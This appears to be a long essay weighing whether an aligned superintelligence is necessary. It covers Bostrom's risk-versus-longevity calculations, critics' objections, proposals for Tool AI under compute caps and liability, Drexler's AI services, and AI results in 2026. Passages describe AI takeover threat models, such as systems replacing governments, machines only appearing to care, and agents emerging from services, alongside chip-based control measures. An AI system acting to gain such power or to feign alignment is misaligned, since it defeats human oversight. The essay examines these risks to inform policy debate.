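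These results assume that a year of life in the distant future is as valuable as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom also tries discounting it by 3% a year. At that rate, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years today, while the 40 years people already have are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never drops from 97% to about 44%. That is still a very high risk to accept, but more than half of the original limit came from giving full weight to distant centuries.

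Discounting also lengthens some of the delays. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best delay goes from zero to 29 years. With a starting risk of 80% that falls by 0.1% a year, it is 612 years. Almost everyone the model counts would be dead by then, so for them this amounts to never launching. The effect reverses if life after the launch would be far better than life now, because impatient people don't want to wait for it.

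Few people would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by making each extra year worth a little less than the one before, using research in health economics to set the size of the effect. He keeps the 3% discount rate and assumes that life after the launch is twice as good. Even in this more cautious version, if the risk that everyone dies starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait 8.4 years and then accept a 21% risk.

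### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, because researchers will then have the real system to study and can use it to help them. In most of his scenarios, people should therefore be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

Bostrom supposes that once AGI exists, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause is about nine months when the risk today is 20%, and 1.3 years when it is 50%. If people could also speed up AGI, the best plan in both cases would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

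Pauses of 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in Bostrom's results because he assumes that safety research slows down at those points. The results therefore mostly restate his guesses about the pace of research. If the burst of progress after AGI never came, there would be much less reason to hurry towards AGI. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

People alive today also differ in which launch date best serves their own interests. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, with no discounting. By Bostrom's formula, someone with ten years left should want to wait about four months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait almost thirteen years. He thinks that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If society gives extra weight to the worst off,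 the best date for society as a whole also moves earlier.

Bostrom lists many ways in which pausing AI could backfire, though he doesn't conclude that governments should refuse to pause. He says a pause could come too early, push research into secret programmes or less careful countries, or require a system of control that later turns totalitarian. He also shares the worry that a temporary ban might never end. This could happen without any bad faith. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, waiting a few more decades will always suit them, and by the end of those decades a new group with the same reasons for delay will have replaced them.

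### If medicine gets there first

All of these calculations use a figure of about 40 years for the remaining life of people without superintelligence, so the results depend heavily on how much ordinary medicine can achieve. If ordinary medicine raised the average remaining life to 400 years, the limit on acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 71% (1 − 400/1,400). If it could give people the full 1,400 years, the limit would be zero, and launching superintelligence would make sense only if doing so also made life better.

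Medicine could have this effect even if its success were uncertain. A 26% chance of living 1,400 years and a 74% chance of living 40 also give an average of about 400. The limit falls in proportion to the chance that people get the same treatment some other way, so a 50% chance would halve it to about 49%. The simple choice between now and never assumes that this chance is zero.

Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could push the best launch date back considerably. The breakthrough might come from AI short of AGI, from specialised uses of AGI that don't require full deployment, or from medicine developed without AI. Even before a treatment arrived, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in fifty years instead of now if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. They would face five years at today's death rate and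 forty-five at roughly a tenth of it, which carries about the same risk of death as nine and a half years at today's rate. The delay would allow fifty years of safety research.

He doubts this will happen quickly. New treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach most of the world. He thinks a breakthrough without superintelligence is more plausible if AGI is several decades away.

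The best pause in Bostrom's models gets longer when he adds a breakthrough that lowers the death rate. Suppose AGI is available today with an 80% risk, and the death rate immediately drops to the level he expects from superintelligence. With a 3% discount rate, the best pause rises from about 6 years to 18, and with a 1.5% rate it is 34 years. People should still launch eventually because he assumes that life afterwards will be twice as good. But they would no longer need superintelligence to stay alive. They would be taking a risk to make long lives better, so they would have to ask whether anything safer could improve their lives as much.

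Damon Sasi, who writes on the forum LessWrong, objected that the paper never examines how likely a breakthrough in life extension is without superintelligence. Bostrom works through eight scenarios for safety progress and several discount rates, but treats life extension without superintelligence as a side case. Sasi finds this strange because the paper draws its emotional force from 170,000 deaths a day. He thinks its real point of view is that of someone over sixty with cancer and no family. Bostrom replied that he had added some remarks elsewhere in the discussion, but apologized that none were numerical.

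In those remarks, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make waiting more attractive. He said that progress had been slow so far, and that expensive treatments might not reach enough people to make a global difference. AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which he took as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. Asked about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, he said he thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up.

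DaystarEld's objection is strong. The paper shows that superintelligence would be very valuable to people now alive *if* nothing else is likely to save them. Slow progress so far is a reason to think that nothing else will, but it is far from an estimate of how likely that is. Bostrom's own list of other possible sources of a breakthrough implies that superintelligence isn't strictly necessary for very long lives. At most, he can claim that it is the most likely way for people already forty or seventy to get one in time, and even that requires a comparison he hasn't made.

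Flourishing may not require such a long life. Someone who has eighty good years flourishes in the ordinary sense. Bostrom discusses a view he calls the "full cup", on which dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond that age adds little. On this view, the best date to launch superintelligence is much later, because the old have little to gain and the young might lose the normal lifespan they could otherwise expect.

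Bostrom rejects the idea of the full cup, which he thinks appeals to people mainly because old age now tends to bring illness, loneliness and a bleak future. None of these need apply to someone if medicine has restored their youth. He cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, even when ill. But the patients were thinking about months, so the study is little evidence of how much anyone would value a nine-hundredth year of life.

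### Counting only the living

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his views about AI, found the paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it counts only existing people and mostly measures their well-being, not what they want. He suspects that if you asked an ordinary person what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they wouldn't say even 1% and would find the question absurd.

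Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, even though launching a superintelligence would put everyone's life at risk. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey", which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. In his view, if anyone calls the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what the person-affecting view implies.

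Bostrom had answered much the same complaints on LessWrong, where the researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper in just this way, which Bostrom called plausible. Bostrom said that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a better, more complicated view, and that it helps to study such parts one at a time. Kulveit also objected that the surgery analogy gives the patient no say. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the odds. That seems right, but it leaves open whose decision a launch would be. Bostrom expects that, in practice, processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate will settle it.

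Kulveit had also complained that people want things that years of life don't capture, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that grandparents might prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people might prefer an earlier one for their parents' sake, so the two could roughly cancel out. This works only for relatives who are already alive. He said that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside. But existing people have this wish, so leaving it out ignores some of what matters to the people he is counting.

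Oliver Habryka made the same point more forcefully, comparing the view to that of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't care whom they kill to avoid it. If earlier generations had reasoned like this, he said, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The simplest model does imply that any generation with 40 years left should have risked everyone's lives for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on people alive today than on those who might live in the distant future. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

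Another commenter cited a footnote where Bostrom says that the risk of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. If so, the simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people to give the other 3% very long lives. Nearly everyone would find the second deal monstrous. And anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first deal is worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have children.

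Bostrom answered that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy goes up when the risk is below 97%, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable". He added that killing people might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that a lottery would leave people with extremely unequal lives even if everyone had an equal chance. The first part of this reply is fair, but if a deal that nobody should take can raise average life expectancy, then a higher average isn't enough reason to launch. The average also doesn't show who benefits. If only one person in ten received the treatment, the average after a success would be 176 years and the limit would still be 77%, even though the other nine would have risked their lives without any benefit.

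The conclusions also change a great deal if people care even a little about future generations. One commenter rebuilt the timing model and supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the delay before launch grows from eight months to eleven years. People's remaining life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to about 1,000, and by Bostrom's formula the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

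A defender of the paper argued that most people do care mainly about those already alive, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues. Participants in that survey did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. That may be true, but a tenth is not much to ask. Binder modelled the same choice earlier, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), and found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more.

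## The case that aligned superintelligence is sufficient but not necessary

Much of what Soares and Bostrom want from a superintelligence is work that people already do, though slowly and often badly. Doctors cure diseases, diplomats prevent wars and philosophers argue about how to live. So someone can agree that an aligned superintelligence would secure a good future and still doubt that it is the only way to get one.

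### The argument in four steps

1. A fully aligned superintelligence would bring about a good future.
2. It would do so by carrying out particular tasks, such as curing disease, preventing war and settling moral questions.
3. Nothing shows that any of these tasks is beyond every other means, given enough time.
4. An aligned superintelligence is therefore an enabler. It would make a good future quicker and more likely, but a good future does not require it.

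People who argue for superintelligence often describe its benefits in a way that fits this argument. Bostrom writes that it could "enormously accelerate" advances in medicine, help countries avoid war, counter new bioweapons and advise on decisions that affect the whole world. Suleyman, in an essay for Microsoft AI, warns that without AI the gains of the coming decades "look much harder to come by", which implies that they are still possible.

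History also gives the third step some support. The physicist Michael Nielsen worries a great deal about dangerous technology, but he thinks humans have so far handled the problems science creates surprisingly well. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he says he would probably leave such worries to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon.

But the third step is only that nobody has shown the tasks to be impossible by other means. This is a good answer to someone who is certain we need superintelligence, but it doesn't show that anything else will work. All the tasks also have to succeed. If a good future required ten independent achievements, and people without superintelligence had a 90% chance of each, they would have only about a 35% chance of all ten.

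The argument applies less clearly to moral questions than to diseases. A fully aligned superintelligence would aim at what people would want on full reflection, so in a sense it would only be predicting where human thought was heading. People could do that thinking themselves over a few thousand years. However, it is much less obvious how a civilisation would know it had finished reflecting than how a doctor knows a patient has recovered.

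Soares rejects the claim that other means would be enough, at least for the best futures, because he thinks some problems are too large for human working memory. He is much closer to accepting it for less ambitious outcomes, as his fairly optimistic odds for humans left alone suggest. He could also object to treating superintelligence as just a tool. If the best future includes superintelligent minds, they are part of the goal, and nothing could replace them except perhaps greatly enhanced humans.

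Bostrom's person-affecting argument concerns the condition "given enough time". People who are already seventy won't live to benefit from whatever medicine may achieve in three centuries.

Nielsen questions whether alignment would bring a good future. He points out that an obedient machine could do terrible damage on behalf of Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult. This is a serious problem for a machine that is only intent-aligned. A fully aligned machine would refuse, though other critics doubt that even full alignment would be enough for a good future.

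### What people could do instead

*Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI*, a LessWrong post from November 2023, lists fourteen technologies, reforms and ideas that don't depend on AGI. Its writer, known to readers as Max, uses "AGI" loosely enough to include superintelligence.

Max was responding to the belief, common among people who fear AI, that the world will stagnate or collapse unless aligned AGI saves it. One of Max's examples is the blogger Scott Alexander, who expects a future without AI to be "short and grim". Alexander thinks people would most likely kill themselves with synthetic biology. If they don't, he expects economic stagnation, authoritarian politics and falling birth rates to wear civilisation down. Anyone who believes this has a reason to accept more danger from AI to get it sooner.

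Several of Max's examples are technologies. Solar and nuclear power could make energy abundant, and Max thinks the remaining obstacles are increasingly regulatory. Robots and existing AI could do much of the drudgery in factories, restaurants and cleaning. Gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, could wipe out malaria or the mosquitoes that carry it.

Other examples are reforms, such as taxing land value, requiring licences for fewer occupations and building new cities. Max is particularly keen on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A company with a new drug might only have to convince bettors that the drug was safe and effective enough, while private insurers competed to cover the liability. Max also hopes that the effective altruism movement would direct a good part of the new wealth towards reducing poverty and disease and improving the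 treatment of animals.

Cryonics is the example that bears most directly on Bostrom's argument. Max guesses that people who want to live forever should push for better cryonics and a more stable civilisation, not for AGI as fast as possible. A superintelligence could probably revive a well-preserved brain about as easily as it could stop a living person from ageing. If so, someone who died during a long delay might not have lost anything, and Bostrom's reason for hurrying would be much weaker. This only works if the freezing preserves whatever makes someone the same person, and if an institution keeps the body cold for perhaps centuries.

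The last example is dath ilan, Yudkowsky's fictional planet where the typical inhabitant shares his most important traits. Its people are therefore much cleverer, kinder and better at cooperating than we are, and they do well without AGI.

Max doesn't claim that any of this is likely. In the post, Max calls some of the ideas speculative and extremely unlikely to succeed on their own, and asks readers to imagine that humanity has the time and space to flourish. Max also aims for a good *medium-term* future, in which things go well without AGI "at least for a while".

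In the comments, Max went further and agreed that AGI is eventually necessary, though not sufficient, for a good future, but rejected the short deadline that people attach to this view. The post therefore gives some support to the idea that people could flourish in the ordinary sense for a long time without superintelligence, but almost none to the idea that they could do without it forever. One commenter came closer to that second position, guessing that most LessWrong readers would expect a fairly smooth path to "The Glorious Future" in a world that coordinated not to build AI.

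### Fiction, birth rates and rockets

Max meant the post to cheer people up and was surprised that so many argued with it. One commenter objected that dath ilan is not evidence of anything, because nobody has tested it. The real world had recently been through a pandemic, and the commenter thought biological risks, collapsing birth rates and other trends would probably be fatal without advanced AI.

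A reply defended using an imaginary premise to work out what else would be true. That is reasonable, but the premise here is something like a median IQ of 140, and the fiction doesn't explain how Earth would get there. People in the thread suggested better education, genetic engineering and the spread of good advice on the internet, though the person who proposed the first two would not call them likely to work.

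Another commenter argued that the world's population will shrink this century, leaving fewer people to invent things and more old people to look after. The commenter thought AGI matters because the supply of intelligence would no longer depend on the number of humans. Someone replied that people could make progress on birth rates without AGI if they really tried. A shrinking population is a good reason to expect slower progress. To show that progress would *stop*, the commenter would also need to show that the population keeps falling and that no lesser AI can make up for the missing researchers.

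Several people thought Max had chosen fields where little was happening. For example, researchers can't quickly test whether a treatment extends human life, because they have to wait for the patients to age. The commenter who raised this thought AI might predict the effects in advance, but saw no reason why it had to be AGI, since a specialised successor to AlphaFold, the system that predicts protein shapes, might be enough. The same commenter observed that nobody can buy a ticket to the Moon, more than fifty years after the first landing. A long argument followed about whether the rocket company SpaceX could survive without government money, and ended with the admission that it would exist but look very different.

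The harshest critic told Max that many of these problems had been stalled for longer than Max had left to live. This commenter expected the next 60 to 100 years to resemble the last 60, with more regulations and an older population. Medicine would be the hardest case, because an ageing body has thousands of interacting variables and no human doctor can learn them all. The commenter thought that stopping ageing without superintelligence might take ten generations of trial and error, during which about 80 billion people would die.

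This is a strong objection to waiting, but it implies that humans would eventually solve even the hardest problem on the list, given enough time. The forecast also assumed that governments would ban AI while it was still primitive. They did not, and a halt today would leave people with far more capable tools than they had in 2023.

One commenter suspected that pessimism about stopping superintelligence and pessimism about everything else both come from doubt that governments can act together. If governments did stop superintelligence, that would be evidence that they could handle other problems too. I think this is right if the halt comes from a treaty that countries freely sign and keep.

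 A permanent dictatorship could also stop superintelligence, as Soares imagines, and its success would suggest nothing of the kind.

Max noticed that the critics were about as skeptical of land taxes and life extension as Max was of most plans for aligning a superintelligence. Someone who doubts that humans can solve hard problems should presumably also doubt that they can solve alignment, which is one of the hardest.

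### How much a delay costs

On the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might come to exist, going slowly could be justified even if it led to eighty billion deaths. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with what looks like an argument for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, each second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

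But galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay we could realistically cause is tiny in comparison. Suppose the future would be equally valuable in each of the next billion years. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that value, and raising the chance of having such a future by one percentage point would gain about as much. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a thousand-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

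Slow routes are therefore serious options. If superintelligence could cure ageing and end war in five years, and humans alone would need five hundred, on the impersonal view the delay would matter so little that a small advantage in safety would outweigh it.

Aliens of the kind Soares expects would shorten the acceptable delay, because they could take whatever they reached before humans did. Even so, if each year of delay shrank the 250-million-light-year radius of his sphere by a full light-year, humanity could wait more than 800,000 years before losing 1% of the volume. Discounting the future would shorten the acceptable delay much more. If people cared 1% less about each successive year, reducing the risk by one percentage point would typically justify a delay of only a year or two.

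The argument also assumes that the slow route ends in the same place. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now usually use that phrase for expansion into space that fails or goes wrong, although Bostrom's calculation was about delayed expansion. On the impersonal view, a civilisation loses almost nothing if it takes ten thousand years to reach the stars, but nearly everything if it never works out how to get there.

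The wait also has to be safe. If other dangers had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, a ten-year delay would cancel the whole one-point gain. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He thinks people will probably discover some eventually if science continues under its present institutions. He also expects superintelligence to make this happen much sooner, so his worry is not a straightforward reason to hurry.

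In 2003, Bostrom recognized that the person-affecting view leads to a different conclusion. If no one alive today will live to see the stars settled, extinction would shorten each living person's life by an average of perhaps 40 years. He considered this a very important concern, in the same broad class as poverty, hunger and disease, but not one that overrides all others. If some people alive today might survive that long, however, they have an enormous amount to gain, and he thought it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1%. They would need advanced technology to arrive quickly, so they would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. In his 2026 paper, he tries to calculate that balance.

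### Degrees of necessity

Let *V* be the value of a future without superintelligence, as a share of the value of a future with an aligned one. Superintelligence is strictly necessary if *V* is 0, and people lose nothing by forgoing it if *V* is 1. Someone who cares mainly about ordinary flourishing might put *V* at 0.9, while someone who wants a near-best future across many galaxies might put it at 0.01.

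Let *p* be the chance that a superintelligence launched now would be aligned, and count success as worth 1 and failure as worth 0. Launching now is then worth *p*, so it beats forgoing superintelligence, which is worth *V*, only if *p* > *V*. People should accept at most a 10% chance of failure if *V* is 0.9, but up to 99% if *V* is 0.01. This may seem to imply that anyone who thinks superintelligence is necessary must accept almost any risk of failure to get it.

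But people can also wait. Suppose *p* is 0.6, humanity has a 0.9 chance of surviving the wait, and a superintelligence launched afterwards has a 0.8 chance of being aligned. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is better than 0.6. This comparison doesn't depend on *V*, so even if *V* is zero and humanity will eventually need superintelligence to achieve anything, waiting is still better.

The table shows how the best choice changes with these numbers.

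| Assumptions | Launch now | Wait, then launch | Never launch | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above, with *V* = 0 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0 | Wait |
| The same, with *V* = 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.80 | Never launch |
| *V* = 0, with only a 0.7 chance of surviving the wait | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0 | Launch now |
| *V* = 0, with alignment improving only to 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0 | Launch now |
| *V* = 0, *p* = 0.05, then a 0.5 chance of survival and 0.9 of alignment | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | Wait |

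In the original example, waiting is better as long as humanity has more than a 75% chance of surviving the wait. If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, humanity could wait about 287 years before its chance of survival fell to 75%. At 1% a year, it could wait less than 29 years.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* treats the wait as continuous. People should keep waiting as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a successful launch exceeds the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If the danger from AI falls by 10% a year and the other risk is 0.1% a year, they should launch once the danger from AI reaches about 1%. Binder also finds that if the other risk never falls below some fixed level, people should eventually launch however dangerous the machine is, because otherwise something else is certain to destroy them. Assuming such a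 level makes *V* zero, and anyone who thinks people could prevent wars and pandemics by other means would reject that assumption.

The model with *V* and *p* leaves out the people who die during the wait. If one person in forty dies each year, as Bostrom assumes, and people alive today get nearly all their gains after the launch, a wait of just over seven years lowers the value of waiting for them from 0.72 to 0.6, the value of launching now. A forty-year wait lowers it to about 0.26. The model also leaves out the chance that the wait never ends. If *V* is zero and a temporary ban has a one-in-five chance of becoming permanent, waiting is worth 0.58, slightly less than launching now.

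No single person decides for humanity, either. Binder points out that selfish actors may accept more danger than is best for everyone, so publishing a new safety technique could make extinction more likely. The technique might make launching a superintelligence safe enough to tempt a government that fears nuclear war, while leaving it too dangerous for the world.

Some failures might also be worse than extinction. If a failed launch would be as bad as an aligned one would be good, and *V* is 0.5, launching now is better than never launching only if *p* is above 0.75. *V* compares a future without superintelligence to what an aligned one would actually bring, so if alignment turns out to secure less than people hope, *V* rises and superintelligence is less necessary as well as less sufficient.

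## The view that limited AI tools can deliver most of the benefits

How much people would lose without superintelligence depends on what other AI they could use. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and the chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that they could still get nearly everything they want from AI. He wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and to allow AGI only if its makers can guarantee that it is safe. Companies would keep building what he calls "Tool AI".

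### Three properties in one machine

Aguirre sorts AI systems by their autonomy (how much they do without supervision), their generality (how many kinds of task they can do) and their intelligence (how well they do them). A self-driving car is highly autonomous, but it can only drive. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes very well and does nothing else. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could discuss almost anything, but it was below expert level and did little without instructions. People have to supply whatever each system lacks, so they stay in charge.

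A system with all three properties, at the level of the best human experts, would not need them. When he wrote, only humans combined the three. He thinks this combination makes such a machine both valuable to companies and dangerous to everyone else, because it could replace a worker, then a whole firm, and eventually a government.

He would object even if the machine were aligned. He asks readers to imagine running a company where everybody else works a hundred times as fast. The boss might like the results, but would soon be approving decisions without understanding them. He thinks a person in charge of a superintelligence would be like a fern in charge of General Motors. Even with "do what the fern wants" in the bylaws, the fern could not enforce it.

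This objection is weaker against a fully aligned machine than against an intent-aligned one, because a fully aligned machine might choose to leave decisions to people. But Aguirre thinks making a machine care about people is far harder than making it behave as if it did, and humanity would have to risk everything on having succeeded.

### What the law would permit

Aguirre proposes five tiers of regulation. The examples in this table follow from his definitions.

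| System | Example | What its makers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | An early voice assistant | Nothing |
| Strong in one | AlphaFold, a self-driving car | Possibly show regulators that it is safe, depending on its use |
| Strong in two | A general expert that takes no actions by itself | Register it before training, then pass independent safety audits |
| Strong in all three | AGI | Get a safety plan approved before training, then guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm |
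| Above either cap on computing | Superintelligence, he hopes | Stop, unless countries agree to raise the cap |

He would make developers strictly liable for any harm AGI did, and in some cases hold executives personally liable, instead of banning AGI outright. He hopes this would deter companies from building it until they could control it. Weaker, narrower or more passive systems would be exempt from this strict liability.

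The caps would be 10²⁷ operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. The training cap is about fifty times the number used to train GPT-4, and AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as many as GPT-4. Most specialised scientific systems would therefore need far less computation than the cap allows.

The cap on running speed restricts reasoning models far more than models like GPT-4. He estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second to read and write at human speed, so at least ten thousand copies could run at once under the cap. But he estimates that OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, used about 10²⁰ operations per second to match human speed on abstract puzzles, so the cap would have allowed only one copy to work at that speed.

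He thinks governments could enforce all this through the chips, because very few companies can make them. A chip could require regular permission to keep running, and its response time to a signal could reveal its location. The United States would start with a pause and then negotiate with China and other countries.

The caps would become less effective over time. Aguirre cites research on image recognition which found that the computing needed for a given level of performance fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a system trained at the cap five years later would be as capable as one that would have needed almost a hundred times as much computing when the cap was set. He therefore expects governments may have to lower the cap or replace it with rules about what systems can do.

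Growth in the number of large models would push regulators to raise their compute thresholds, while better algorithms would make a lower threshold safer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and concluded that regulators would have to cope with the extra models or raise their thresholds.

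### The benefits Aguirre expects

In his chapter on tools, *Engineering the future*, he writes that people "may lose surprisingly little" by containing AI in this way. He argues that physics doesn't need an artificial physicist because it already has physicists, who would do better work with better tools, and that the same goes for doctors and chemists. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that refining models the size of GPT-4, without building bigger ones, could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth".

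Limited AI tools can still have some general ability. A company might use half its permitted computing for general training and the other half to make the same system superhuman in one field. Several such systems could also work together, with communications that people could follow. Aguirre hopes some tools would help people cooperate, for example by mediating disputes or letting officials query a summary of what millions of residents want.

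He also thinks the limits would protect wages. He cites modelling by Anton Korinek and collaborators in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of people's jobs, then collapse once it takes over too much. But he expects even limited tools to displace many workers, and they could help criminals make weapons or flood public debate with fakes. He gives "a clear...maybe" as his answer to whether people could manage tools this powerful.

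### For now, or for good

Aguirre wants to delay superintelligence. He says people may later choose to build it, once they understand it scientifically and have discussed it worldwide. Even if it turns out to offer something enormous that AI tools can't, he argues that people can wait until it is safe, and that "almost everyone" will still benefit.

That is true if future generations count. But at the death rate Bostrom assumes, more than a fifth of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. Aguirre admits that it would take longer to cure all diseases, which he calls "a real cost". Tools that extended life would make the delay less harmful, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

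A plan to delay superintelligence can still allow AI that goes well beyond modest tools. Rodriguez and Cox introduce a 2026 podcast interview about a planned slowdown in which economic growth would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Aguirre's plan also postpones superintelligence, but people would live very differently under it.

Some people would never build superintelligence. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, describes them as having no interest in a strange transhuman future and preferring to stay in the human world and improve it. They can accept Aguirre's limits but not his plan to reconsider them. Their position is coherent if they want only ordinary flourishing, or even a common-sense utopia, and tools can deliver it.

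### Many services instead of one agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had earlier proposed a different alternative to a superintelligent agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) envisions a large collection of AI services. LessWrong defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task with bounded resources and time. An agent, in contrast, might pursue an open-ended goal indefinitely.

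Translation is one of his examples. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal about the world, but it would finish its job when it had translated the text. It would have no reason to acquire money or prevent anyone from turning it off.

The collection becomes general because one of its services builds new ones. If people need a task done and no existing system can do it, they ask for a system that can. AI research is also a set of tasks, so services can speed up the development of better services without any single machine redesigning itself. Drexler concludes that an AGI agent would add nothing compelling, since people could already get everything it offered from the services.

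His proposal sounds like Aguirre's, and Aguirre cites it, but Drexler sets no limit on how capable the services become. He expects them eventually to reach superintelligent level at almost every task, so the whole collection would be a superintelligence by the usual definition. His argument is that people may not need to put all of that intelligence into one machine with its own goals, and in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity". Even if he is right, he has not shown that people can do without superintelligence.

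An AI agent might do little for society and still be worth a lot to its owner. Someone who wants to get rich without working would happily tell an agent to make money by whatever means it found. Drexler doesn't think the AI services he proposes would prevent this. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, he writes that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge from a world with these services "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

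### What AI delivered in 2025 and 2026

Weather forecasting is good evidence for Aguirre's view. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's hurricane model forecasts three days ahead as well, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead. The extra day gives people more time to evacuate. Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that, in the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model's forecasts of where storms would go beat the US National Hurricane Center's official ones by up to 30% at five days. The model is narrow and passive, and human forecasters still decide what to tell the public.

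Weather forecasting suits a narrow AI system unusually well because meteorologists have decades of records to train it on and can soon check each forecast against the actual weather. There are no comparable records for training a system to prevent wars.

Medicine offers more mixed evidence. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...*, September 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. So AI well short of superintelligence can find a drug good enough to reach the last stage of testing, but nobody yet knows whether this one works well enough to be approved.

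The mathematical results of 2026 came from much more general systems. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work, so it is unclear how much the solution depended on a human idea.

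A clearer case came in October, when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic (October 2026) says one of its models found the central algorithm without any human input.

These results weaken the case that humanity needs superintelligence, because the systems that produced them fall short of it. The systems far exceeded human mathematicians, but only on particular problems. The results also weaken Aguirre's case that people need only tools. In mathematics, these agents came close to combining the three properties he wants to keep apart, and it's far from obvious that human mathematicians with narrower tools would have solved the same problems this decade.

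His proposal might still have permitted some of this work. If 10,000 agents shared his cap on running speed equally, each would get 10¹⁶ operations per second. That is enough for a model like GPT-4 to keep up with a person, but much less than he thought o3 needed. Whether the Navier–Stokes effort would have been legal depends on how much computing the agents used. The agents would probably also have needed the approval he reserves for AGI.

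Drexler's account fits the proofs better. Proving a theorem is a bounded task, even if thousands of agents work on it with little supervision. A computer can check the proof, so people can trust it without trusting the agents. This is an important reason the agents' autonomy was fairly safe here, and it doesn't apply to running a company or advising a government.

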